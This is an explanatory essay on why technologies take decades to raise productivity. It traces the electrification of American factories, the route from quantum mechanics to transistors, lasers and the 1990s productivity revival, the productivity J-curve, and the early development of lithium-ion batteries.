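*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This is compatible with the finding that the gap due to lower intensity of use widened from one technology to the next. If one country gets the telephone thirty years before another, the head start matters a great deal at first but very little a century later, so their levels of use converge. Any gap due to lower intensity remains after the effect of the head start has faded.

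The gap in intensity seems to close for the newest technologies, but the mobile data measure how many people a network covers, whether or not they own a phone or can afford a data plan. On this WIPO measure, developing economies match advanced ones for 3G and exceed them by 35 percent for 4G. Average intensity across the sampled countries is only 43 percent of the level in advanced economies for cellphones and 44 percent for the Internet. Access to 5G is also far from equal. WIPO reports that 12 percent of Africans had it in 2023, compared with 74 percent of Europeans. The evidence supports faster access to mobile signals, but it is too early to say the same of intensive use.

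The economic effects of a discovery depend more on how intensively it is used than on when it was first used. Measured by first use, a country with one electrified factory has adopted electricity, but its productivity statistics will look the same as before.

### Stages that may have slowed

Adoption lags are measured from invention, so we can't use them to tell whether the time from discovery to invention has changed. In clean energy, that time seems to have grown. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, combined patent applications with data on the scientific papers behind them and found that the average lag between a finding's publication and its use in a clean energy patent has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. Clean technologies also depended more on science than "dirty" ones did, so a delay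 at this stage matters more for them.

Truncation is less of a worry when lags are measured back from patents to the papers they cite than in studies that follow new papers forwards. But citation lags can grow without engineering getting slower. Online databases have made old papers easier to find, so inventors may now cite a twenty-year-old paper that they would once have missed. A maturing field also has more old work to cite. The result is reasonable evidence that not every stage is getting faster, but weaker evidence that turning a given finding into a device takes three years longer than it used to.

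WIPO's evidence on medicine concerns how quickly knowledge spreads between countries. It measures the lag between a patent and its first citation by a patent from another country, ignoring citations that come more than five years later. The average lag fell from about 2.8 years in the early 1970s to less than 2 by 2020. Lags for biopharmaceutical patents were initially 5 percent shorter than average and were 10 percent shorter by the early 2000s, but in the 2010s they became as much as 25 percent longer than average. With an average of around 2 years, that is a lag of about 2.5 years, only slightly shorter than the field's roughly 2.7 years in the early 1970s.

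The growing number of patents may explain part of the general speed-up. If citations arrive at random, twice as many of them will halve the average wait for the first one, even if no inventor learns of foreign work any sooner. This makes the biopharmaceutical reversal more notable, but the reversal is still a change of months in how soon inventors cite each other. It doesn't measure how long a drug takes to reach patients, which depends mostly on work done after the patent.

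## Why did electricity take forty years to raise productivity?

American factories began using electric motors in the early 1880s, but manufacturing productivity grew slowly until about 1919 and then surged. This is now economists' standard example of a general-purpose technology that takes decades to raise productivity. The science and the main inventions existed long before the surge, but electricity made little difference to factory output until firms rebuilt their factories around it.

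### From Faraday to the factory

In 1831 Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the electric generator, or dynamo. More than forty years passed before commercial use. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) traces this delay through later inventions. In 1867 several inventors had the idea of using a dynamo to power its own electromagnets, and a machine built on this idea made electricity cheap enough for lighting. The Swan-Edison lamp followed in 1879, and Thomas Edison's central generating stations in New York and London in about 1881.

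The usual figure of forty years is measured from those power stations. The lag from Faraday's discovery to the productivity surge was almost ninety years, more than half of which passed before the first central station opened.

People also benefited from electricity well before the surge. Early power stations mainly supplied lighting, then trams and railways. A household or shop that installed electric light in the 1880s benefited that same evening, though productivity statistics record little of it. Factories came later, and in Britain they began to use motors on a large scale only around 1900.

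### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine usually drove all the machines in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings, and from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

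The first electric factories put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw its power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

The next step, in the 1890s, was group drive. Each group of machines got its own motor and a short shaft, so a firm could shut down one department while the rest kept working. It could also put departments in separate wings, which long shafts had made difficult. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so saving a quarter of it cut total costs by less than 1 percent. The machines in each group still stood in line with a shaft, and belts still filled the space above them.

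Unit drive, the final step, gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order in which work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move materials anywhere in the building because no belts were in the way. Long shafts wasted power, which had favoured compact factories with several floors, and their weight had required a strong structure. Wires carried power over the same distance with little loss and weighed almost nothing, so a firm could put up a light, single-storey building and send materials through it in a line, with much less carrying back and forth.

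Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Manufacturers who tried it found that it raised output, and that this mattered far more than the cost of the extra capacity. At an engineers' meeting in 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from early enthusiasts, so they may be too high for the average factory.

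### The surge of the 1920s

The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity's share of manufacturing power rose in the same decade from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Devine's figures show the longer run-up:

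| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. David and Wright take this as evidence of a common cause, since a handful of unrelated inventions would have helped only a few industries. They also cite the amount of capital used per unit of output, which fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s after rising in all of them between 1899 and 1909. Electrification reduced the need for shafts, belts and heavy buildings, and a faster flow of materials got more out of each machine.

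But electricity's share of power doesn't explain the timing very well. Between 1899 and 1919 the share rose by almost 50 percentage points, but output per hour grew by only 28 percent. In the next ten years the share rose by 25 points and output per hour grew by 72 percent. If electricity caused the surge, the way factories used it must have mattered more than how many motors they had.

Unit drive fits the timing better. Devine concludes that it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used it, so Devine infers the date from engineers' debates, machine tool design and the spread of power from utilities. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. The link between unit drive and the surge is therefore plausible, but we can't test it directly with national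 data.

Paul David had made the general argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. According to Edquist and Henrekson, he suggested that the full effect of such a technology may take 40 to 50 years to appear in the usual statistics. He also argued that productivity growth began to rise only once about half of factory power was electric. As evidence, he showed that industries that added more motors in the 1920s tended to see a larger acceleration in productivity, though this relationship accounted for only about a quarter of the differences among 15 industries.

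### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. The logic is easiest to see by separating running costs from capital costs. Let $r_e$ and $k_e$ be the running cost and capital cost per unit of output in an electric factory, and $r_s$ and $k_s$ the same costs in a steam-powered one. A firm that is building a new factory should choose electricity if

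$$r_e + k_e < r_s + k_s.$$

A firm that already owns a steam-powered factory has spent $k_s$ and can't get it back (ignoring any resale value). It should switch only if

$$r_e + k_e < r_s.$$

Suppose running costs are \$75 with electricity and \$90 with steam, and capital costs are \$20 either way. Electricity is cheaper for a new factory, at \$95 against \$110. But the owner of an existing steam factory would pay \$95 to switch and only \$90 to carry on, so it makes sense to wait. If factories last forty years and the industry isn't growing, firms replace one in forty each year. Half the factories would still use steam twenty years after every builder had switched to electricity. The investment boom of the 1920s shortened the wait because firms built many new plants.

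Some evidence suggests that old capital doesn't fully explain the delay. British coal mines and cotton mills, which had invested heavily in steam, were slow to electrify. But textile mills in the United States switched quickly, and Edquist and Henrekson cite research finding that the industries quickest to adopt electricity had been heavy users of steam. Old equipment probably delays a switch most when the new technology is only slightly cheaper to use.

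For many years electricity had no such cost advantage. *How They Won the Market*, a history of electric motors, notes that the motors could hardly compete with established steam engines on energy costs. Electricity became cheaper as utilities replaced steam engines with large turbines and merged local systems into regional networks. Generating a kilowatt-hour took 7.3 pounds of coal in 1902 and 3.4 pounds in 1917. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of it. Utility power was especially important to small firms, many of which could not afford their own power plant.

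Regulation was part of the delay. David and Wright argue that utilities could build regional networks more easily once political changes largely freed them from municipal control. State regulation replaced local regulation, and investors funded holding companies that managed whole regions. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when the real price of power fell substantially. Britain made the change later. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933.

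Factories also needed different machines. In 1901 manufacturers still generally designed machine tools for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models to unit drive, but one engineer complained that the industry needed "a complete re-design". Even in 1928, a textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Alternating-current motors, which Westinghouse began to sell in 1892, were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. This became less of a problem as factories bought more specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds.

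Faster research would not have shortened all of these delays. More engineers might have developed good turbines and suitable machine tools years earlier. They could have done less to speed the replacement of a sound steam-powered factory with twenty years of life left, unless they made electric factories so cheap that scrapping the old one was profitable.

### How much of the surge was due to electricity?

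David and Wright attribute the rise in productivity to expensive labour as well as electricity. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the United States before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws ended this mass immigration. After 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave firms a reason to reorganise work, choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. Electrified factories also made reliable workers more valuable, because a mistake in one place could disrupt the whole flow of production.

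Wages also jumped in Britain, and its factories were electrifying too, but TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. If they are right, electric motors and high wages together were not enough to produce a surge on the American scale.

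Early estimates of the gains from unit drive support the same conclusion. If it raised output by 25 percent from the same inputs, converting every factory within ten years would have raised manufacturing TFP by 25 percent. The actual rise in the 1920s was 76 percent. The estimates predate the most advanced electric factories, so the eventual gain may have been larger. But those factories also used Henry Ford's assembly-line methods, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processes. David and Wright treat these as part of the broader process of electrification, although some did not strictly require it.

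Other economic historians doubt that electricity reliably produces a surge in productivity. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use per worker and labour productivity in manufacturing in five countries. They found that productivity growth sped up in the United States, and more gradually in Britain and Japan. In France it sped up in the 1920s and then stalled. Germany's growth rate rose from 2.1 percent a year before 1914 to 2.8 percent in 1925–38, but growth varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Britain, France and Germany had these different results even though they had adopted electricity along similar paths.

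This is good evidence that electrification does not always bring a productivity surge of a certain size. It is weaker evidence that electricity had little effect, because the Depression and national policies could have hidden a gain. Ristuccia and Solomou's earlier paper, *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, emphasised that manufacturing productivity growth accelerated in every country studied except Germany, and that the acceleration was correlated with the spread of electricity.

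They also looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. But five years that include a slump and a recovery is a short time to look for the effects of rebuilding factories. The figures also measure how much electricity an industry used, not whether its factories had changed their layout.

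Data on individual factories avoid some of these problems. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) used new records of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Well-run firms may have electrified first and improved faster anyway, but the result supports the view that electricity helped the factories that adopted it.

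### Steam, electricity and information technology

Edquist and Henrekson found a lag of about 140 years for steam power and 40 to 50 years for electricity and information technology. The starting dates are not equivalent, so these figures do not show that the lag shortened by two-thirds. The table adds a lag for electricity that starts with Faraday.

| Technology | Clock starts | Productivity growth rises | Approximate lag (years) |
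|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Britain, after 1850 | 140 |
| Steam | Watt's separate condenser, 1765 | Britain, after 1850 | 85–90 |
| Steam | High-pressure engine | Britain, after 1850 | 20–40 |
| Electricity | Faraday's induction, 1831 | US manufacturing, 1920s | 90 |
| Electricity | First central stations, about 1881 | US manufacturing, 1920s | 40 |
| Information technology | Transistor, 1947 | United States, late 1990s | 50 |

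Thomas Newcomen's engine burned a lot of coal and was used mostly in mines. James Watt's design used much less fuel, but steam spread widely through factories, railways and ships only after engineers had developed reliable high-pressure boilers. Steam looks no slower than electricity if its lag is measured from the high-pressure engine, and electricity looks about as slow as Watt's engine if its lag is measured from Faraday's work. The comparison therefore supports a lag of several decades for all three technologies, but it doesn't show that the lag shortened steadily from one to the next.

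The productivity figures may also be misleading, because early price data mostly ignore improvements in quality. If a motor's power doubles while its price stays the same, the statistics may record no gain. The economist John Kendrick, cited by Edquist and Henrekson, estimated that labour productivity in American electrical machinery grew by 3.9 percent a year in the 1920s, more slowly than in manufacturing as a whole, which is surprising for the industry at the centre of the change. In Sweden, one company's motor prices fell by about 70 percent between 1919 and 1929, while consumer prices fell by 37 percent. Using price indexes that account for a motor's power and speed, Edquist and Henrekson estimate that labour productivity in the Swedish industry grew by 11 to 12 percent a year.

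Stronger competition could explain some of the fall in prices, but the gains from making motors were probably still larger than Kendrick's figures show, and some may have come before the 1920s. Several countries, including the United States, adjust computer prices for quality, so their statistics could include gains from information technology that the older figures for steam and electricity would have left out.

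## How did quantum mechanics lead to transistors, lasers and measurable growth?

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in 1925–26, Bell Labs had a working transistor in 1947, and American productivity growth picked up in about 1995, about seventy years after the theory. Transistor hearing aids were on sale by the end of 1952, only five years after the first working transistor. Most of the seventy years were spent finding pure materials, learning to make many transistors at once, discovering new uses for them and reorganising firms around computers.

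### What engineers could learn from band theory

People used semiconductors, which conduct electricity better than insulators and worse than metals, long before anyone could explain them. In the 1920s, radio amateurs pressed a fine wire against a crystal and searched for a spot where current would flow in only one direction. The one-way flow made the crystal a rectifier, which they needed to detect a broadcast. Yet in 1931 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli advised against working on semiconductors, which he called "a filthy mess", according to the Computer History Museum's *1931*.

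That same year Alan Wilson, a British physicist, used quantum mechanics to explain how semiconductors conduct. In his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) called Wilson's theory fundamental to everything that followed. An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When atoms join to form a crystal, these energies spread into continuous bands with gaps between them. Electrons in a completely full band carry no net current. Metals conduct well because they have a partly filled band, whereas a semiconductor has a full band and, above a small gap, an almost empty one.

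A semiconductor therefore conducts only if heat lifts electrons across the gap or impurities supply something to carry the current. An arsenic atom in a germanium crystal has one more electron than its bonds use, and the spare electron can move away. A gallium atom has one too few, which leaves a "hole" that moves through the crystal like a positive charge.

Engineers could learn from this that tiny amounts of impurity control how a semiconductor behaves, so they should purify the crystal and then add the impurities they want. One antimony atom for every ten million germanium atoms makes a large difference.

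They could also compare materials. The number of electrons that heat lifts across a gap of energy $E_G$ is roughly proportional to

$$e^{-E_G/2kT}$$

where $kT$, the typical energy of heat, is about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. The gap is 0.67 electronvolts in germanium and 1.1 in silicon, so silicon should have fewer of these stray electrons by a factor of about $e^{8.6}$, or 5,000. Stray electrons leak through a device that is supposed to be off. According to Ross, in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age*, engineers understood from the beginning that silicon would make better transistors for most purposes. They still needed more than six years after the first germanium transistor to make one from silicon.

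Band theory left a lot unexplained. Wilson's own 1932 explanation of rectifiers was wrong, and three other physicists found satisfactory ones only in 1938. Experiments resolved little, because most of them used copper oxide and selenium, which were commercially useful but hard to control. When a measurement disagreed with the theory, either the theory or the sample could be at fault. Physicists also could not use the theory to work out how to purify silicon or design an amplifier. Julius Lilienfeld had proposed a semiconductor amplifier in 1925, before Wilson's theory, but all attempts to build one had failed for reasons nobody yet understood.

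### From radar to the transistor

The pure materials came from wartime work on radar. Radar sets using wavelengths of a few centimetres needed a rectifier to process the returning signal, and vacuum tubes were too noisy and unstable at such high frequencies. Silicon rectifiers could do the job, but they were so erratic that radar operators carried several and swapped them until one worked. Seitz recalled in *Research on Silicon and Germanium in World War II* (1995) that much of the trouble came from using the crude silicon that steelmakers added to molten steel.

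Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, happened to be advising the chemical company DuPont on a replacement for poisonous lead paint. The DuPont group also worked on silicon and soon produced it with significant impurities of only about one part in 100,000. Meanwhile, physicists at Purdue University purified germanium, and the Computer History Museum's *1941* traces the slab in the first transistor to their work. The war probably sped up these advances by some years, since the peacetime market for such pure crystals was small.

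Mervin Kelly, research director at the telephone company AT&T's Bell Labs, worried that slow mechanical switches and short-lived vacuum tubes would eventually hold back the telephone network. In 1945 he set up a group to study semiconductors, with a solid replacement for the tube as a long-term goal. The group concentrated on germanium and silicon because they were simple elements that readily formed good crystals. It tried to build an amplifier much like Lilienfeld's, using an electric field to change how well the crystal conducted, and failed as he had.

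John Bardeen, the group's theorist, suggested that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface were blocking the field. While studying the surface, he and Walter Brattain pressed two strips of gold foil onto germanium, a tiny distance apart. On 16 December 1947 the device amplified a signal. Bardeen said the device worked on a principle the group had not anticipated. Theory had led them to the right materials and question, but they found the transistor by experiment.

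By late January 1948, William Shockley, the group's leader, had a detailed theory of a sturdier design, the junction transistor, in which a thin layer of one type of semiconductor lies between two layers of the other. The group did not make a good one until April 1950. The main obstacle was the lack of pure, uniform material, according to the Computer History Museum's *1951*. The chemist Gordon Teal argued for growing large single crystals, but few colleagues listened, so he built the equipment himself with little support from managers.

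Another Bell Labs researcher, William Pfann, developed zone refining in 1950–51. He passed a tube of germanium through heating coils so that a molten zone moved along it. Impurities tended to stay in the liquid, and the moving zone carried them to the end. Repeated passes could leave as little as one impurity atom in ten billion. Silicon needed a different version because it melts at 1,415°C, compared with 937°C for germanium, and reacts with almost any container. Henry Theuerer clamped a silicon rod upright and melted a small section, which surface tension held in place without a container.

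Bell Labs made a silicon transistor in January 1954 but considered the process unattractive for production. Texas Instruments, which Teal had joined, made its own in April and put it on sale, according to the Computer History Museum's *1954*.

By then germanium transistors were already in use. The first commercial product was a Sonotone hearing aid, which went on sale in December 1952 for \$229.50 and contained one transistor and two vacuum tubes. Transistors were expensive, but hearing-aid users would pay for a device that was small and used little power. By 1954, 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. The lag was only five years partly because the transistor improved an existing product and buyers did not have to change anything else.

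Transistors were still far from wide use in 1954. The industry had made only about a million germanium transistors in total by then, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*.

### From one transistor to thousands

Engineers now had to make transistors cheaper, faster and more reliable. Ross, a former president of Bell Labs, estimates that the science took about five years and this engineering about eight more. A transistor's speed depended mainly on how quickly charges could cross its middle layer. The time they take to diffuse across grows with the square of the layer's thickness, so a layer one-tenth as thick should be up to a hundred times faster. Manufacturers could make layers about 10 micrometres thick, which gave frequencies close to 10 megahertz. In 1954 Charles Lee made a layer of about 1 micrometre by letting impurities diffuse into the crystal's surface,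 and his transistor reached 500 megahertz.

In 1955 two Bell Labs researchers discovered that a film of silicon dioxide could block impurities from diffusing into silicon. Manufacturers could cut windows in the film to choose exactly where the impurities went. Others adapted photographic methods from printing to make the windows small and precise. No equivalent film worked on germanium, which soon lost its place as the main semiconductor material.

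Reliability was a more embarrassing problem. Makers had advertised transistors as having nothing to wear out, but moisture easily damaged them. Most engineers thought the oxide film was contaminated and had to come off after manufacture. In December 1957 Jean Hoerni, a physicist at the new company Fairchild, wrote down the idea of leaving the film in place to protect the device. Fairchild was busy getting its first products into production and did not pursue the idea at first. In 1959 Hoerni developed it into the planar process, which produces flat transistors under a protective layer.

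The integrated circuit puts several components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958, but its loose wires made it unsuited to mass production. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Fairchild, found the practical version when a patent attorney asked him what else the planar process could do. He realised that metal lines on top of the oxide could connect all the components underneath, according to the Computer History Museum's *1959*. The first computers to use integrated circuits were in military and aerospace systems, where saving weight and power justified the price.

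The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, began with a 1969 request from a Japanese firm for Intel to design 12 custom chips for a printing calculator. Intel's engineers proposed four chips instead, one of them programmable for other products. The programmable chip became the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Microprocessors gained wide acceptance with better designs in 1974, and cheap variants made the first popular personal computers possible.

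The table gives the lags between the main dates:

| Start | Years to first product (1952) | Years to microprocessor (1971) | Years to US productivity revival (from 1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics (1925) | 27 | 46 | 70 |
| Wilson's band theory (1931) | 21 | 40 | 64 |
| Transistor (1947) | 5 | 24 | 48 |
| Microprocessor (1971) | – | – | 24 |

### The laser and the problem of unforeseen uses

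The laser took longer than the transistor to go from theory to a working device. In 1917 Albert Einstein described stimulated emission, in which light of the right frequency makes an excited atom release more light of the same frequency. Most atoms are ordinarily not excited and absorb more light than they release, so amplifying light requires exciting more than half of them. In 1954 Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University achieved the equivalent with ammonia molecules in a device that amplified microwaves, which they called a maser. Townes had worked on radar during the Second World War, and microwave research relied on equipment and skills from wartime radar. Theodore Maiman built the first laser, which amplified visible light, in 1960.

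The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), uses the laser to argue that people often can't predict what an invention will be good for. Bell Labs' lawyers were at first reluctant to patent it because they saw no relevance to telephones. Yet the first transatlantic optical cable, in 1988, used lasers to carry about 40,000 conversations at once, while the best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138.

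The cable needed much clearer glass. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at a British telecommunications laboratory, calculated that optical fibre would be practical if it lost no more than 20 decibels per kilometre, which leaves at least 1 percent of the light after a kilometre. The fibres of the time lost 99 percent of the light in about twenty metres. The American glassmaker Corning met the target in 1970, but the cable under the Atlantic was not completed until eighteen years later.

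Two American inventors patented the barcode in 1952, before anyone had built a laser, and supermarkets began to use laser scanners in 1974. Stores first needed a suitable light source, cheap computing, and agreement within the grocery trade on one code.

Unforeseen uses were also important for the transistor. Bardeen told Seitz that he had thought of it mainly as an efficient, long-lived complement or substitute for the vacuum tube, and that the scale of integrated circuits had surprised him. Transistors began replacing tubes within five years, but cheap computers, a much larger use, arrived decades later. A productivity gain that depends mostly on later uses will come long after the first product.

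It is less clear how much time better foresight would have saved. If Bardeen had imagined the microprocessor in 1947, nobody could have built one, because the planar process did not exist. Townes and his collaborator Arthur Schawlow did expect lasers to be useful in communications, which the title of their 1960 patent mentions, but they lacked the glass this required. Lack of foresight explains a delay best when the means already exist and nobody uses them, as when Fairchild set aside Hoerni's idea. Rosenberg's cases are good evidence that experts misjudge an invention's uses, but weaker evidence that these mistakes caused most of the delay.

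### Solow's paradox and the productivity revival

By the 1980s American firms had been buying computers for three decades, but output per hour of work was growing only about half as fast as it had before 1973. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. Growth in output per hour then roughly doubled, to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004.

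Growth accounting helps to explain both the paradox and the revival. In a simplified form, it divides growth in output per hour as follows:

$$g_{Y/H} = s_c\, g_{K_c/H} + s_o\, g_{K_o/H} + g_q + g_A$$

Here $g_{K_c/H}$ is the growth in computer capital per hour of work, and $s_c$ is the share of national income that this capital earns. The next term is the equivalent for other capital. The last two terms are the contribution of a more skilled workforce, $g_q$, and TFP growth, $g_A$.

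If computers earn 1 percent of national income and the amount of computer capital per hour worked grows by 15 percent a year, they add only 0.15 percentage points to growth. That would be hard to notice, because growth often changes by more from one year to the next. In 1994, the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers made up only about 2 percent of American firms' capital in the early 1990s. This small share explains part of the paradox. If computers earned 5 percent of income and computer capital per hour worked grew by 20 percent a year, they would add a full percentage point.

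In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel found that growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. They attributed about two-thirds of this increase to information technology. Firms throughout the economy were using more computers, software and communications equipment, while computer manufacturers were becoming more productive. The first effect counts as growth in capital and the second as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), so measuring TFP alone would miss much of the impact of computers.

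Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh reached broadly similar conclusions in *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000). Jorgenson later emphasised the role of chips. Around 1995, chipmakers began introducing a new generation every two years instead of every three, and prices fell faster. If he is right, improvements to the transistor almost fifty years after its invention helped determine when the revival came.

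This method can't prove that computers caused the growth. It assumes that capital contributes as much as it earns, so it could attribute a gain to firms' computers even if many were badly used. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the improvement in TFP was largely confined to the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, and that some of the rest came from a temporary boom. But productivity kept growing quickly after the boom ended and firms cut their spending on computers. Neither a temporary boom nor firms' computer spending at the time explains that well.

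### The productivity J-curve

A possible explanation is that firms had also made investments that the statistics missed. National accounts treat much of the complementary investment that computers need, such as new procedures and staff training, as an ordinary cost, even though it creates lasting value. Firms first use workers and machines to build these unmeasured assets, which later help produce measured output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures therefore understate productivity growth early in the life of a general-purpose technology and overstate it later. They compare this with the rebuilding of factories for electric power.

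For a simple version, suppose $Y$ is measured output and $X$ is measured inputs. Let $N$ be the value of new unmeasured assets, $U$ the stock built up so far and $r$ the yearly cost of using that stock, including wear. Then

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \frac{Y}{X}, \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{Y+N}{X+rU}.$$

A hypothetical firm uses \$100 of labour and machines a year to make \$100 of goods. For two years it diverts \$10 of those inputs a year to reorganising around computers and makes only \$90 of goods a year. Once the reorganisation starts to work, the firm makes \$110 of goods a year with the same measured inputs. Its \$20 investment, at a yearly cost of 20 percent, adds \$4 a year to its true inputs.

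| Year | Goods made | Unmeasured investment | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$100 | \$0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | \$90 | \$10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | \$90 | \$10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | \$110 | \$0 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity drops by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, although the firm never became less productive and its real gain was 6 percent. On a graph, the dip and rise look roughly like a J. The error would fade once the unmeasured investment and the stock stayed in steady proportion to the rest of the firm.

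Nobody can observe the hidden assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices. If \$1 of computer equipment is associated with more than \$1 of extra market value, they attribute some of the difference to training, procedures and similar assets acquired with it. But investors may also pay more for a firm because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic, and either would make the hidden investment look larger than it was.

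Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, with the adjustment, the level of American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the effect than hardware. The gap was still widening long after the revival, so the official figures were on average still understating growth. It is therefore hard to dismiss the revival as the stage of the J-curve in which official figures overstate productivity growth.

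The same estimates explain little of the productivity slowdown that followed. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same work, noted that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In the United States, growth in output per hour fell by more than one percentage point. Between 2004 and 2017, the gap between adjusted and official TFP widened by only about 0.3 percent a year. Even if the official figures had been right before 2004, unmeasured investment would account for less than a third of the slowdown. The true share is probably smaller, because the gap had already reached 11.3 percent by 2004.

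The J-curve therefore plausibly explains part of the delay between buying computers and measuring a gain, but it is too easy to apply after the fact. Weak productivity growth could mean that firms are investing in unmeasured assets, or that the technology is disappointing. Telling these apart requires separate evidence of the investment, which share prices provide only imperfectly.

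## Why did lithium-ion batteries and other new materials take decades to reach mass markets?

In the 1970s Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable lithium battery that worked on the same principle as those now in phones and cars. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but electric cars remained a marginal product until the late 2010s. The main difficulty before 1991 was finding materials that worked safely together and learning to make them into a reliable cell. Cost then became the main obstacle, and further chemistry research did much to reduce it.

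### How intercalation works

A battery has two electrodes with an electrolyte between them that lets ions through but not electrons. As a lithium-ion battery discharges, lithium in the negative electrode (the anode) gives up electrons, which travel through the phone or motor. The resulting lithium ions cross the electrolyte and rejoin the electrons at the positive electrode (the cathode). Charging moves the ions and electrons back to the anode.

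In many older batteries, chemical reactions break down the electrodes and rebuild them in each cycle, which gradually ruins them. Lithium ions can instead slip into gaps between the layers of certain solids and out again, leaving the solid almost unchanged. Chemists call this intercalation. For a cathode of lithium cobalt oxide and an anode of carbon, charging looks like this:

$$\mathrm{LiCoO_2} \rightarrow \mathrm{Li}_{1-x}\mathrm{CoO_2} + x\,\mathrm{Li^+} + x\,e^-$$

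$$6\,\mathrm{C} + x\,\mathrm{Li^+} + x\,e^- \rightarrow \mathrm{Li}_x\mathrm{C_6}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of the cathode's lithium that moves. Both hosts stay intact, so users can charge the battery hundreds of times before it deteriorates, as pv Europe notes.

### A good cathode was not enough

Whittingham's cathode stored lithium ions in titanium disulfide, but the metallic lithium in his anode made the battery too explosive to be viable, according to ChemistryViews (2019). When such a battery recharges, lithium builds up unevenly on the anode and can form needles that reach the cathode and short-circuit the cell.

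In 1980 John Goodenough, then at Oxford, showed that a cobalt oxide cathode could produce as much as four volts, roughly twice what titanium disulfide gave. The energy a battery stores is its charge multiplied by its voltage, so this was a large improvement. It did not make metallic lithium safer, but chemists could make cobalt oxide with the lithium already inside, so the anode no longer had to supply any. If researchers could find a suitable material, the anode could instead be one that started without lithium and absorbed it during charging.

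Graphite was the obvious candidate for the anode, but the common solvents of the time entered it along with the lithium and pushed its layers apart. Akira Yoshino, at Japan's Asahi Kasei, instead used petroleum coke, a less ordered form of carbon that withstood those solvents. In 1985 he combined it with Goodenough's cathode to make the first commercially viable lithium-ion battery.

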